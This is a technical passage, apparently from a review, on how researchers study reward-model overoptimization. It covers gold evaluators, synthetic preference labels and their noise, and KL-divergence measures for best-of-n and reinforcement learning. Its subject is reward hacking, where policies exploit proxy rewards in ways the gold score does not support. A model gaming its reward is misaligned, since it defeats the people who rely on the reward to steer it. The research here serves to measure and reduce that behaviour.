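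The low price also lets researchers measure grids of conditions. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues tested every combination of proxy size and number of training labels, and averaged many of the results over several random seeds. With human judges, each cell of that grid would have needed new evaluations. Because the gold model's labels are noiseless, unlike human ones, Coste and colleagues could also vary the noise itself, using the same pairs once with the labels intact and once with 25% of them flipped.

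## What should play the part of the gold evaluator?

These savings depend on an automatic evaluator that can label the training pairs and later score the optimized policy. Researchers have used a reward model trained on human comparisons, a strong public reward model, an average of two reward models, a language model that picks the better of two answers, and a rule that computes the right result. Each makes one part of the experiment easier but distorts another.

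### Reward models that return a score

Gao and colleagues originally used a larger reward model trained on human preferences, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. Coste and colleagues chose AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter model because it was close to that size and much larger than their proxies. Such a model returns one number per answer, so researchers can average the scores and fit formulas to them. It also learned from people who judged answers to the kind of prompts that the experiment uses. But the gold scores then depend on one round of data collection, which for AlpacaFarm involved 16 crowdworkers. OpenAI's gold model is also closed, so outsiders can't rerun the 2022 experiment itself, though they can follow its design with a different gold model.

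A strong public reward model solves the access problem. Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which anyone can download, so they didn't need to collect human labels. But they couldn't control what the model had learned to reward. Their prompts came from users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and about a third of the training prompts asked for code. A reward model scores code without running it, so a plausible program with a bug may get a high gold score.

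Wang and colleagues averaged two 8-billion-parameter models from the public Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one based on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. Raw scores from two models have different scales, so the team standardized them first. If s₁ and s₂ are the raw scores, the gold score is

$$z_g = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_1-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + \frac{s_2-\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are each model's mean and standard deviation over one reference set, the initial policies' answers to held-out prompts. Averaging dilutes a quirk that only one model has, and comparing the two models shows where they disagree. It can't remove an error that both share. It also changes the scores less than one might expect. When two standardized scores have correlation ρ, each has correlation √((1 + ρ)/2) with their average. For this pair ρ was 0.925, which gives 0.98, so either model alone would have ranked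 the answers almost identically. The second model is more useful as a check on the first than as part of the score.

### Judges and answer keys

A language-model judge works like AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, and the experimenter reports how often a policy wins. Judges are easy to set up because a strong general model needs only a prompt, so *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* could switch to GPT-4.1 Nano when its proxies grew. However, any difference between its smaller and larger proxies may be partly due to the change in gold evaluator.

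Win rates compress differences between strong policies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that scores 1 point above the reference answers wins 73% of comparisons, and its win rate falls by 23 percentage points if it loses that lead. A policy that scores 4 points above them wins 98%, and its win rate falls by only 3 percentage points if its lead shrinks to 3. The same decline in quality is therefore much harder to detect in a strong policy.

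A judge's verdicts also have no common scale with the proxy's. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* used a 32-billion-parameter judge as its gold evaluator and converted verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. It fitted the ratings separately for each evaluator, so an 800 from the proxy is not comparable to an 800 from the gold judge, and subtracting one from the other does not measure the proxy–gold gap.

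Judges can also favor an answer because of its position, as the AlpacaFarm annotators did. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, found this bias in GPT-4 and added human labeling to compensate. Wang and colleagues showed their judges every pair in both orders. For 15 to 17% of the pairs, the judges chose the same position both times, so their choice depended on the order of the answers.

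When a task has a checkable answer, the experimenter can compute the true reward without a gold model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a hand-written formula that gave points for citations, legal jargon and length. The true reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which tunes a mixture of models on a small sample of gold scores, notes that reference answers can replace repeated queries to a gold model for tasks such as math problems.

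An exact reward can still give misleading results. On 320 held-out questions, training reduced the accuracy of Sahoo and Shenk's policy from 50.0% to 7.2%, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among properly formatted answers, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, though the later figure is based on only about 35 answers. Responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, which cut off the answer line at the end. The measured collapse therefore depends partly on a limit the experimenters set, and Sahoo and Shenk could not tell how much of it came from the limit and how much from a learned tendency to avoid answering.

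The result also depends on how the formula treats a missing answer. The policy's accuracy collapsed, but the average true reward, calculated from the reported rates, fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03. This is because missing answers count as 0 and wrong answers had canceled most of the right ones from the start. Both measures are exact, but neither covers other things a client would want from legal advice, such as a clear explanation.

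### How much larger than the proxy?

The gold model's greater size stands in for the complexity of human judgment, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as a very large reward model that even the proxies used to train models such as GPT-4 can only imitate. The main studies differ widely in how large a gap they leave:

| Study | Gold evaluator | Proxy | Policy | Gold size ÷ largest proxy |
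|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3M to 3B | 1.2B, 6B | 2 |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B | 7M, 44M, 1.3B | 1.4B | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13B | 7B | 7B | 1.9 |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, smaller models | 8B | 1B, 1.5B | same as proxy | 5.3 |
| The same study, larger models | GPT-4.1 Nano (size undisclosed) | 2.8B, 3B | same as proxy | unknown |
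| Aouad and colleagues | 70B | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 4B | 17.5 |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 32B | 0.6B to 14B | 0.6B to 8B | 2.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | two of 8B | 1B to 1.7B | 1B to 1.7B | 4.7 |
| Sahoo and Shenk | answer key | hand-written formula | 8B | none |

(M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters.)

A gold model about twice the size of the proxy is enough to produce overoptimization. Zhang and colleagues built their gold model from LLaMA 13B and their proxies from LLaMA 7B. Under PPO, the gold score peaked and then declined on both the assistant dialogue and Reddit summary datasets, while the proxy score kept rising. The smallest size gap that works is unknown because none of these experiments varies the size of the gold model while keeping the proxy fixed.

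Parameter counts are also a poor measure of the gap, because a proxy can differ from the gold model either by being too small to represent the gold model's preferences or by having seen too few labels. Wang and colleagues held the sizes fixed and trained proxies on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 pairs. Under best-of-64, the share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match fell from 42% to 25% and then 17%. The choice of base model mattered too. With 20,000 pairs, the Qwen proxy predicted 86.6% of held-out gold labels, while the Llama and OLMo proxies, of roughly similar size, predicted about 79%. The Qwen proxy reached that level with only 3,000 pairs.

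A proxy nearly as large as the gold model can therefore still be overoptimized if labels are scarce. But with unlimited labels on every kind of answer, a proxy with the gold model's architecture could learn to rank answers exactly as the gold model does, and increasing n in best-of-n sampling would then never lower the gold score. This is the extreme case of the underestimate that Gao and colleagues warned about.

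Their warning assumes that people are harder to imitate than a gold model, and some evidence supports this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the 32-billion-parameter gold judge learned from 21,000 pairs of stories labeled by Reddit votes and agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. A 4-billion-parameter proxy, which learned from a similar number of pairs labeled by the gold judge, agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of the same 1,000 pairs. People's greater complexity may not explain the whole difference, because votes include random variation that no model could learn, and the two models used different training methods.

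The proxy's accuracy on held-out gold labels is a better guide for designing an experiment than the ratio of model sizes. Researchers can adjust this accuracy by changing the number of training pairs, as Wang and colleagues did to bring all three proxy families to about 79%.

The gold and proxy rewards can also come from the same model, with no capacity gap. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) scores summaries with a reward model and uses the same scores as both true and proxy reward, except at the top of the range. There it replaces the proxy score with one that falls as the true reward rises. The experimenters choose exactly where the proxy is wrong and by how much, which makes it easy to compare selection methods. But because they wrote the decline into the proxy, it is no evidence about learned reward models.

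### Criteria for choosing one

A gold model should agree with existing human comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* justifies its choice of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model by the model's high rank on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The gold model should also detect errors that the proxy misses, because otherwise the experiment has nothing to measure. Wang and colleagues asked policies factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The proxies scored responses that adopted the suggestion about the same as other responses, while the pair of gold models scored them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower.

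Length bias needs a separate check, because a model can do well on human comparisons partly by favoring long answers. Wang and colleagues' gold pair preferred the shorter response in 55.6% of preference pairs. They also estimated that doubling the length of an answer from their trained policies changed the gold score by at most 0.05 standard deviations, but raised the proxy score by 0.08 to 0.12. A gold model with no length bias would disagree with raters who have one, such as AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers, so an experimenter has to decide whether the gold model should represent what raters choose or what is better.

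A gold model should come from a different family than the proxy and should have learned from different data, because shared training can give both models the same errors. Many studies do not meet this standard. Gao and colleagues built every model from GPT-3, Zhang and colleagues built theirs mainly from LLaMA, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses only Qwen3 models. Coste and colleagues did better by pairing a LLaMA-based gold model with Pythia proxies, as did Aouad and colleagues with a Llama-based gold model and Qwen3 proxies. Wang and colleagues' two gold models share a family with two of their three proxies, but the third proxy, OLMo, is independent of both gold models.

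Finally, the scale of the gold score has to stay the same throughout the experiment. Aouad and colleagues divide every gain by one fixed standard deviation, and Wang and colleagues use one fixed reference set. Standardizing each policy's scores separately would give every policy an average of zero and flatten the curve. The scale also affects any labels sampled from Bradley–Terry probabilities. Doubling every gold score raises the probability that a response with a 1-point lead wins from 73% to 88%, so the labels become less noisy even though the gold evaluator's preferences haven't changed.

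Even on a fixed scale, one standard deviation does not mean the same thing for every prompt. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and found that all four distributions had a longer tail of low scores, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75. The creative-writing prompt was the most skewed. Such a distribution tends to have fewer very good answers than a normal curve with the same spread, so there is less to gain from optimization.

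### Checking a gold pair

Wang and colleagues published more checks on their gold evaluator than most experimenters do:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the two gold models | 0.925 |
| The two gold models prefer the same answer | 91.4% of pairs |
| Gemma 4 judge (26B) agrees with the gold score | 85.4% of pairs |
| Gemma 4 judge (31B) agrees with the gold score | 86.4% of pairs |
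| Claude Haiku 5.5 agrees with the gold score | 87.0% of the pairs it decided |
| The gold score prefers the shorter answer | 55.6% of pairs |

The figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 is inflated because the model chose the same position in both orders on nearly a quarter of the reference pairs, and the team counted these as undecided. Counting them as half agreement lowers the figure to about 79%. The 91.4% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both gold models belong to one series from one developer, and shared preference data may account for some of their agreement.

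These results are weak evidence about heavily optimized answers, because the correlation and the length figure come from answers that the initial policies wrote. By the end of reinforcement learning, the policies had moved 112 to 261 nats away from the initial ones, compared with at most 4.5 nats for best-of-256. A failure that is rare at the start can become common over that distance. Suppose that one ordinary answer in 1,000 has some feature that the gold model badly overrates. A check on 444 pairs, or 888 answers, would contain about one such answer, which would hardly change the agreement rate. But best-of-1,000 sampling would draw at least one for 63% of prompts, and would select it if the proxy also overrated the feature.

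The same study also compared gold scores with judges' preferences for optimized policies. Training a policy directly on the gold score, rather than on the proxy alone, raised the gold average from 1.67 to 2.24. It also raised the policy's win rate against the initial policy, as decided by the judges, from 66.6% to 75.7%, so the gold score was still tracking something they valued. In another condition, the gold model rechecked only the answers that one proxy scored far above another. The gold average was 1.67, the same as with no checks, but the win rate was 73.1%. An experimenter with only the gold score would have concluded that the checks achieved nothing. An average and a win rate can differ without either being wrong, since a policy may win more often by small margins.

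An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary text can also fail to predict how it performs during optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, proxies that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than proxies that answered immediately. But training against the immediate-answer proxies produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. This comparison relies on the gold judge's verdicts on optimized stories, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

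Repeating the agreement check on answers from the end of training would address much of this uncertainty at little cost. Wang and colleagues paid 29 cents for 2,100 calls to Claude Haiku 5.5.

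## How are the synthetic preference labels made?

Once experimenters have a gold evaluator, they need pairs of responses for it to compare, a rule for choosing the winner of each pair, and a common scale for the gold and proxy scores. Studies differ on all three, and these choices affect how noisy the labels are and how large the gap between proxy and gold scores appears.

### Where the pairs come from

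Gao et al. and Coste et al. drew both responses in a pair from the initial policy, so that the proxy learned from the kind of text the policy writes when optimization starts. However, when Coste et al. generated responses for labeling, they sampled each word from only the most likely candidates, which together hold 90% of the probability. Their PPO runs sampled from the full distribution, so from the first step the policy could write unlikely words that were rare or absent in the proxy's training data.

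Wang and colleagues had initial policies built on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 each answer every prompt twice, and they trained all the proxies on the same pool of responses. This keeps the comparison between families fair, since no proxy trains only on text from its own family. But 12 of the 15 pairs among the six responses to each prompt combine two families, and when one of the two responses came from Qwen, the gold models preferred it 72 to 74% of the time. A proxy could therefore do fairly well on many pairs just by recognizing the Qwen style.

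Zhang and colleagues reused existing pairs instead of generating new ones. The pairs came from two datasets with human preference labels, Anthropic's 170,000 assistant dialogues and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. They set aside half of each dataset for reward modeling, trained the gold model on that half, and then used the gold model to relabel the same pairs for the proxy. The relabeling is necessary because a proxy trained on the human labels would differ from the gold model wherever people disagree with it, and those differences would look like overoptimization.

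Reusing a dataset avoids generating new responses, but the Anthropic responses came from an unidentified language model, so the proxy did not train on the policy's own answers. The gold model also labeled pairs from its own training data. Models usually fit their training data more closely than new data, so these labels may match human choices better than the gold model's scores on new answers would.

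### Many prompts or many pairs per prompt

Coste and colleagues used one pair for each of 46,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues kept up to six pairs for each of 20,000 prompts, giving 111,515 training pairs and 5,892 held-out pairs. Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts.

The same number of comparisons can cover very different numbers of prompts. Aouad and colleagues always kept 300 pairs per prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset, 600 comparisons, covers two prompts. With one pair per prompt, as in Coste and colleagues, 600 comparisons would cover 600 prompts. Aouad and colleagues' law for how the gain grows with the number of comparisons thus also describes growth in the number of prompts, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

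Pairs can also share responses. In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used each of the 600 responses per prompt in only one pair, which gives 300 comparisons. The same number of comparisons would be enough to compare 25 responses with one another and rank them completely. Their mathematical proof relies on this second design. When the labels are noisy, each response is scored by the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, which averages out much of the noise.

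### Ties and duplicates

A policy sometimes generates the same answer twice, especially to a short factual question. Such a pair is useless for training because the proxy gives both copies the same score, so the loss is log 2 whichever copy is labeled as preferred. Aouad and colleagues excluded identical responses and repeated pairs, and sampled more responses until each prompt had 300 usable pairs. They broke any remaining exact ties in gold score at random.

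Near-ties are more common than exact ties. If two gold scores differ by only 0.01, a hard label still marks the higher-scoring response as the clear winner. Wang and colleagues dropped every pair whose gold scores differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. This removes labels that may reflect quirks of the gold model, but it also removes examples of small differences in quality and leaves pairs that are easier to predict.

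### Three labeling rules

Suppose response A has a gold score of 1.2 and response B has 0.7. A hard label always says that A wins. Under Bradley–Terry sampling, the experimenter draws the label at random, and A wins with probability

$$\sigma(1.2 - 0.7) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.62$$

The third rule starts from hard labels and flips 25% of them at random, so A wins with probability 0.75.

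Doubling every gold score, to 2.4 and 1.4, doesn't change the hard label or the 25% flip rate, but it raises the probability that a sampled label favors A to σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73. The scale of a gold model's scores depends mostly on accidents of its training, so the noise level of sampled labels does too.

Sampling and flipping also put the errors in different places. The table gives the probability that a label names the response with the lower gold score:

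| Gap between gold scores | Hard label | Sampled label | Sampled label, scores doubled | Hard label, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 48% | 45% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 38% | 27% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 27% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 0% | 5% | 0.2% | 25% |

Most errors from sampling fall on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm because the two responses are almost equally good. Flipping is equally likely to mislabel any pair, even when one answer is excellent and the other is terrible. Errors from sampling seem closer to honest disagreement between people, while errors from flipping seem closer to carelessness or misread instructions.

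Gao and colleagues tried sampled labels, found the results noisier, and used hard labels instead. Aouad and colleagues ran their experiment with both kinds of label. They sampled the labels once and kept them fixed during training, and sampling changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues sampled the labels and then mislabeled 30% of the pairs at random. If mislabeling means flipping, A wins in the example with probability 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.3 ≈ 0.55, so the label is only slightly better than a coin toss. Even with a gap of 3, about a third of the labels would be wrong.

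### How much noise is realistic?

Coste and colleagues chose a 25% flip rate because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of pairs or more. But if two annotators each mislabel 25% of pairs independently, they disagree on 37.5% of pairs, because they agree only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Simulating 25% disagreement would take a flip rate of only about 15%. The 62.5% agreement implied by the chosen rate is still within the 60 to 75% range that Coste and colleagues give for human annotators, but near the noisy end.

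The labels that Aouad and colleagues sampled are also noisy by this standard. If the worse response is labeled as better with probability q, two independently sampled labels disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at least q because q is never above one half. On average q was 33.6%, so two simulated annotators would agree on at most 66.4% of pairs, compared with the 73% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for their labelers. The comparison is rough because both responses in each pair came from the same model, and people might also find such pairs harder to tell apart.

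An experimenter can control this noise by dividing the gap between gold scores by a constant β before applying the logistic function. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the effect of the noise depends on the ratio of β to the standard deviation of the gold scores. Their experiment used the raw scores, so β was 1. If the gaps between those scores followed a normal distribution, an error rate of 33.6% would imply that the gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.9, and doubling the scores would lower the error rate to about 23%. Readers can't tell the noise level from the fact that a study used Bradley–Terry labels, so the share of changed labels is worth reporting too.

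### Why hard labels distort the proxy's scores

The proxy's training loss depends on the difference Δ between its scores for the two responses. If the labels on pairs like this one say that A wins a fraction q of the time, the average loss is

$$-q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

Its derivative with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − q, so the loss is lowest at

$$\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

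Suppose the gold scores of two responses differ by 0.5. Let q be the probability that the label favors the response with the higher gold score, and let Δ be the proxy reward model's score for that response minus its score for the other. With sampled labels, q is 0.62 and the expected loss is lowest when Δ is 0.5, the same as the gold gap. With 25% of labels flipped, q is 0.75 for every pair, so the best Δ is always log 3, whatever the gold gap. With hard labels, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ is best.

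A real proxy's score differences stay finite because it cannot order every pair correctly and because training stops. But a proxy trained on hard labels gives two responses very different scores when it is easy to predict which is better, even if one is only slightly better. Gao and colleagues call hard labels miscalibrated because they leave out how confident the gold model is.

Training on the probability 0.62 itself, known as a soft label, would avoid both this distortion and the noise of sampling. But it would also give the proxy information that a single human choice does not contain, making the synthetic problem easier than the real one. None of the five studies trains its proxies this way.

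### Putting both models on one scale

After training, Gao and colleagues shifted the gold and proxy models' scores so that the initial policy's mean score was zero, and they scaled the gold scores to unit variance. They also multiplied each proxy's scores by the factor that gave the lowest loss on a validation set of soft labels.

For example, suppose two pairs have gold gaps of 0.5 and 1.0, so their soft labels are 0.62 and 0.73, and a proxy scores the better response 2 points higher in both. The best single scaling factor is about 0.37, which shrinks both differences to 0.74. The proxy is no longer overconfident on average, but the two differences are still equal, because a single factor cannot restore information about gap sizes that the proxy did not learn.

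These corrections do not affect best-of-n sampling, because shifting or stretching the scores does not change which response scores highest. Gao and colleagues also expected little effect on reinforcement learning, because Adam, their training algorithm, adjusts for the overall size of the loss. That argument applies to runs without a KL penalty, which were nearly all of theirs. With a penalty, halving the proxy's scores changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way as doubling β in the penalty formula, so the experimenter needs to settle the scale before training.

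Wang and colleagues instead standardized the proxies the same way as their gold models, on the same reference answers from the initial policies. This choice changes the size of the gap. If the standardized scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, best-of-n sampling from the reference answers raises the gold score by ρ times as much as the proxy score. The proxies that Wang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold score, so the gold score would rise about 29% less than the proxy score, no matter how light the optimization is.

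Rescaling on soft labels would shrink the proxy's scores to roughly the gold scores they predict, and most of this gap would disappear. The gaps that Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues report are therefore not directly comparable. The point where the gold curve turns down is better for comparing studies because it does not depend on how the proxy is rescaled.

### What held-out accuracy tells

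Zhang and colleagues held back 10% of their pairs to measure the proxy's accuracy, as Gao and colleagues had done to measure loss. A random split of the pairs also separates the prompts when each prompt has only one pair. With 300 pairs per prompt, however, it would put responses to the same prompts on both sides, and the measured accuracy would be weak evidence of how the proxy performs on new prompts. Aouad and colleagues avoided this by validating on 512 comparisons from 64 prompts that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. Wang and colleagues used separate prompts for reward modeling, reinforcement learning and evaluation.

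Label noise limits how high the measured accuracy can go. A perfect copy of the gold model would match only 75% of labels if 25% were flipped, and only 66.4% of the sampled labels of Aouad and colleagues. For random flips at rate ε, the true accuracy a follows from the measured accuracy m:

$$a = \frac{m - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

If 25% of labels are flipped at random, a proxy that matches 65% of the labels agrees with the gold model on 80% of pairs. This calculation does not work for sampled labels, because their errors are concentrated on pairs with similar gold scores, which the proxy is also more likely to get wrong.

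Noise in the held-out labels would affect how to interpret the reported accuracies. The 60 to 75% accuracy of Coste and colleagues' proxies would correspond to 70 to 100% true accuracy if 25% of all the held-out labels were flipped. Zhang and colleagues report 69% on the dialogues and 76% on the summaries. The summary figure exceeds 70%, the maximum possible if 30% of the held-out labels were flipped. Either the held-out labels were cleaner than the training labels, or the mislabeled pairs received random labels, half of which would be right by chance.

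Accuracy also depends on which pairs the experimenter kept. Dropping near-ties raises it, and so does including cross-family pairs in which one family usually wins. A proxy with 80% accuracy in one study can therefore be weaker than a proxy with 75% accuracy in another.

Even within a study, held-out performance poorly predicts how a proxy will behave under optimization. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same noiseless data, changing only the random seed. Their validation losses differed slightly. The proxy with the highest loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n sampling, but others with lower losses did. Wang and colleagues matched two proxies at 79.8% accuracy and found that they rewarded different behavior. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they cannot reveal errors on the kinds of answers that only an optimized policy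 writes.

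## How is optimization pressure measured, and is KL divergence a good measure?

Researchers nearly always plot overoptimization curves against KL divergence. They calculate it from n for best-of-n sampling and estimate it from sampled responses for reinforcement learning. Each method has its own errors, and the same KL value can correspond to very different amounts of optimization.

### The best-of-n formula

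For a given prompt, each possible response has a rank v between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the initial policy's responses with a lower proxy score. A response with v = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the initial policy's responses. If every response has a different score and no single response is common, a response sampled from the initial policy is equally likely to have any rank, so the density of v is 1 between 0 and 1.

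Best-of-n returns the highest-ranked of n draws. If ranks run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the top rank falls below v only if all n draws do, which has probability vⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the top rank, n·vⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the likelihood of a response at rank v compared with a single draw. With n = 16, the top response becomes 16 times as likely and a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

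The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns:

$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \log\big(n v^{n-1}\big)\,dv = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\log v\,dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because the remaining integral equals −1/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 |
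| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.90 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

The formula contains neither the proxy nor the policy, so it measures how strongly the procedure selects but not whether it selects good responses. A proxy that gave every response a fixed random score would produce 4.5 nats at n = 256, the same as a perfect proxy, but selecting with it would not improve the gold score on average.

### Repeated responses and tied scores

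Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which many studies treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original policy. Their simplest example is a policy with two possible outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, where the proxy prefers output 1. Best-of-n returns output 0 only if all n draws are 0, so output 1 has probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the true KL divergence approaches but never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing.

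The derivation above fails here because a common response occupies an interval of ranks instead of a point. Selection cannot favor one part of that interval over another, since every part is the same response. The response's probability is multiplied by the average of n·vⁿ⁻¹ over the interval, and averaging the ratios before taking logarithms can only lower the KL divergence. The same happens when different responses have the same score and the experimenter breaks ties at random. Suppose a judge gives grades from 1 to 5 and 10% of the initial policy's answers earn a 5. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most return a random answer from that 10%, so its KL divergence from the initial policy cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats.

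The error is negligible when repeats are unlikely. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This bound is tiny for long answers sampled with full randomness but not for short factual ones. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, an open model, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula loose even at n of about 20. As n grows, the error grows at least like log(nε), where ε is the initial probability of the top-scoring response.

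They also propose an estimator that uses the probability the initial language model assigns to the response best-of-n returned. It follows the true value closely in their examples and never exceeds the formula. They could not prove that the estimator is, on average, an upper bound on the true value, though tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, state the bound with its assumptions and derive a looser one for soft best-of-n. This variant draws one of the n candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × proxy score), instead of always taking the top one. If scores lie between 0 and R_max, its KL divergence is at most

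$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\beta R_{\max}}}$$

With n = 256 and βR_max = 2, the bound is about 2.0 nats, compared with 4.5 for ordinary best-of-256. As β grows, the bound approaches log n, which is about 1 nat looser than the usual formula. The pressure therefore depends on β as well as the number of draws, so a study that uses soft selection has to report both.

An overstated KL divergence puts the best-of-n points too far to the right on a plot, so best-of-n gains more per nat than published curves suggest. The peak still occurs at the same n. Wang and colleagues follow the corrected reading, describing the KL divergence of best-of-256 as "at most" the formula's value.

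### Every n from one pool

Plotting gold scores against this axis requires a gold score estimate for every n. The pool estimator described earlier produces all of these estimates from one set of N responses. It weights the response with the i-th lowest proxy score by C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose a pool has four responses whose gold scores, from lowest to highest proxy score, are 0, 1, 2 and 1:

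| n | Weight of gold score 0 | Weight of 1 | Weight of 2 | Weight of 1 (top proxy score) | Estimated gold score | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1.33 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

This is a small overoptimization curve. Light selection discards the worst response, and heavier selection settles on one that the proxy overrates.

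If the pool is instead split into separate groups, the estimate depends on the split. For example, splitting four responses into two pairs gives a best-of-2 estimate of 1.0 or 1.5. The average over the three possible splits is 1.33, which the pool estimator gives without requiring an arbitrary choice of split.

The estimate is noisiest at the largest n because the top response has weight n/N. Aouad and colleagues tested 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each and evaluated n up to the full pool, so their last point depends on 128 responses. If the gold scores of selected responses have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error there is about 0.09, about three times that of the last point of Coste and colleagues, who used 1,000 prompts. Neighboring points share most of their responses, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that its shape is real. A pool several times larger than the largest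 n, or a repeat with new responses, would give a better check.

Aouad and colleagues also used their pool to imitate reinforcement learning. They weighted each response in proportion to exp(β × proxy score), a method called exponential tilting, which gives the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence. They then computed the KL divergence of these weights from equal weights. This is exact for the pool but can overstate the divergence of the underlying procedure. With a very large β, all the weight goes to the top response, and the pool calculation gives log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. But drawing a new pool and returning its top response is best-of-8,192, for which the formula gives 8.0 nats. When the two methods are plotted on the same KL axis, a difference of up to 1 nat can come solely from how KL was calculated.

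### Estimating KL during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no formula of this kind, because the divergence depends on what the policy has learned. Instead, the experimenter samples responses from the current policy and computes, for each one, the same log ratio ℓ that appears in the KL penalty. For a language model, ℓ is a sum over the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). The average of ℓ over these responses is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence.

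Individual values of ℓ vary a lot. If ℓ follows a normal distribution with mean K, the true KL divergence, its variance must be 2K, because the average of e^(−ℓ) over the current policy's responses always equals 1 when both policies can write the same responses. At K = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.14, so an average over 256 responses has a standard error of 0.009 and can easily be negative, even though the true divergence is never negative.

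Coste and colleagues rejected the plain average for these reasons, its high variance and its negative values. They used an estimator from a 2020 note by John Schulman, the average of half the squared log ratio:

$$\widehat{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell^2\right]$$

It comes from expanding the identity above. If ℓ is small, e^(−ℓ) is about 1 − ℓ + ℓ²/2. Since the average of e^(−ℓ) is 1, the average of ℓ must be close to the average of ℓ²/2. When ℓ is not small, the omitted terms matter. For the normal case, the average of ℓ² is its variance plus its squared mean, 2K + K², so the estimator returns

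$$K + \frac{K^2}{2}$$

| True KL (nats) | Average of ½ℓ² | Standard deviation of ℓ | Standard deviation of ½ℓ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01005 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 4.5 | 47 |
| 100 | 5,100 | 14 | 1,420 |

At 0.01 nats, the squared estimator of KL divergence is ten times less noisy than the plain average and almost unbiased, but at 10 nats it is ten times noisier and gives six times the true value. Overoptimization experiments with reinforcement learning mostly operate at tens or hundreds of nats, where the plain average is precise. With 256 responses at 10 nats, its standard error is about 0.3 nats.

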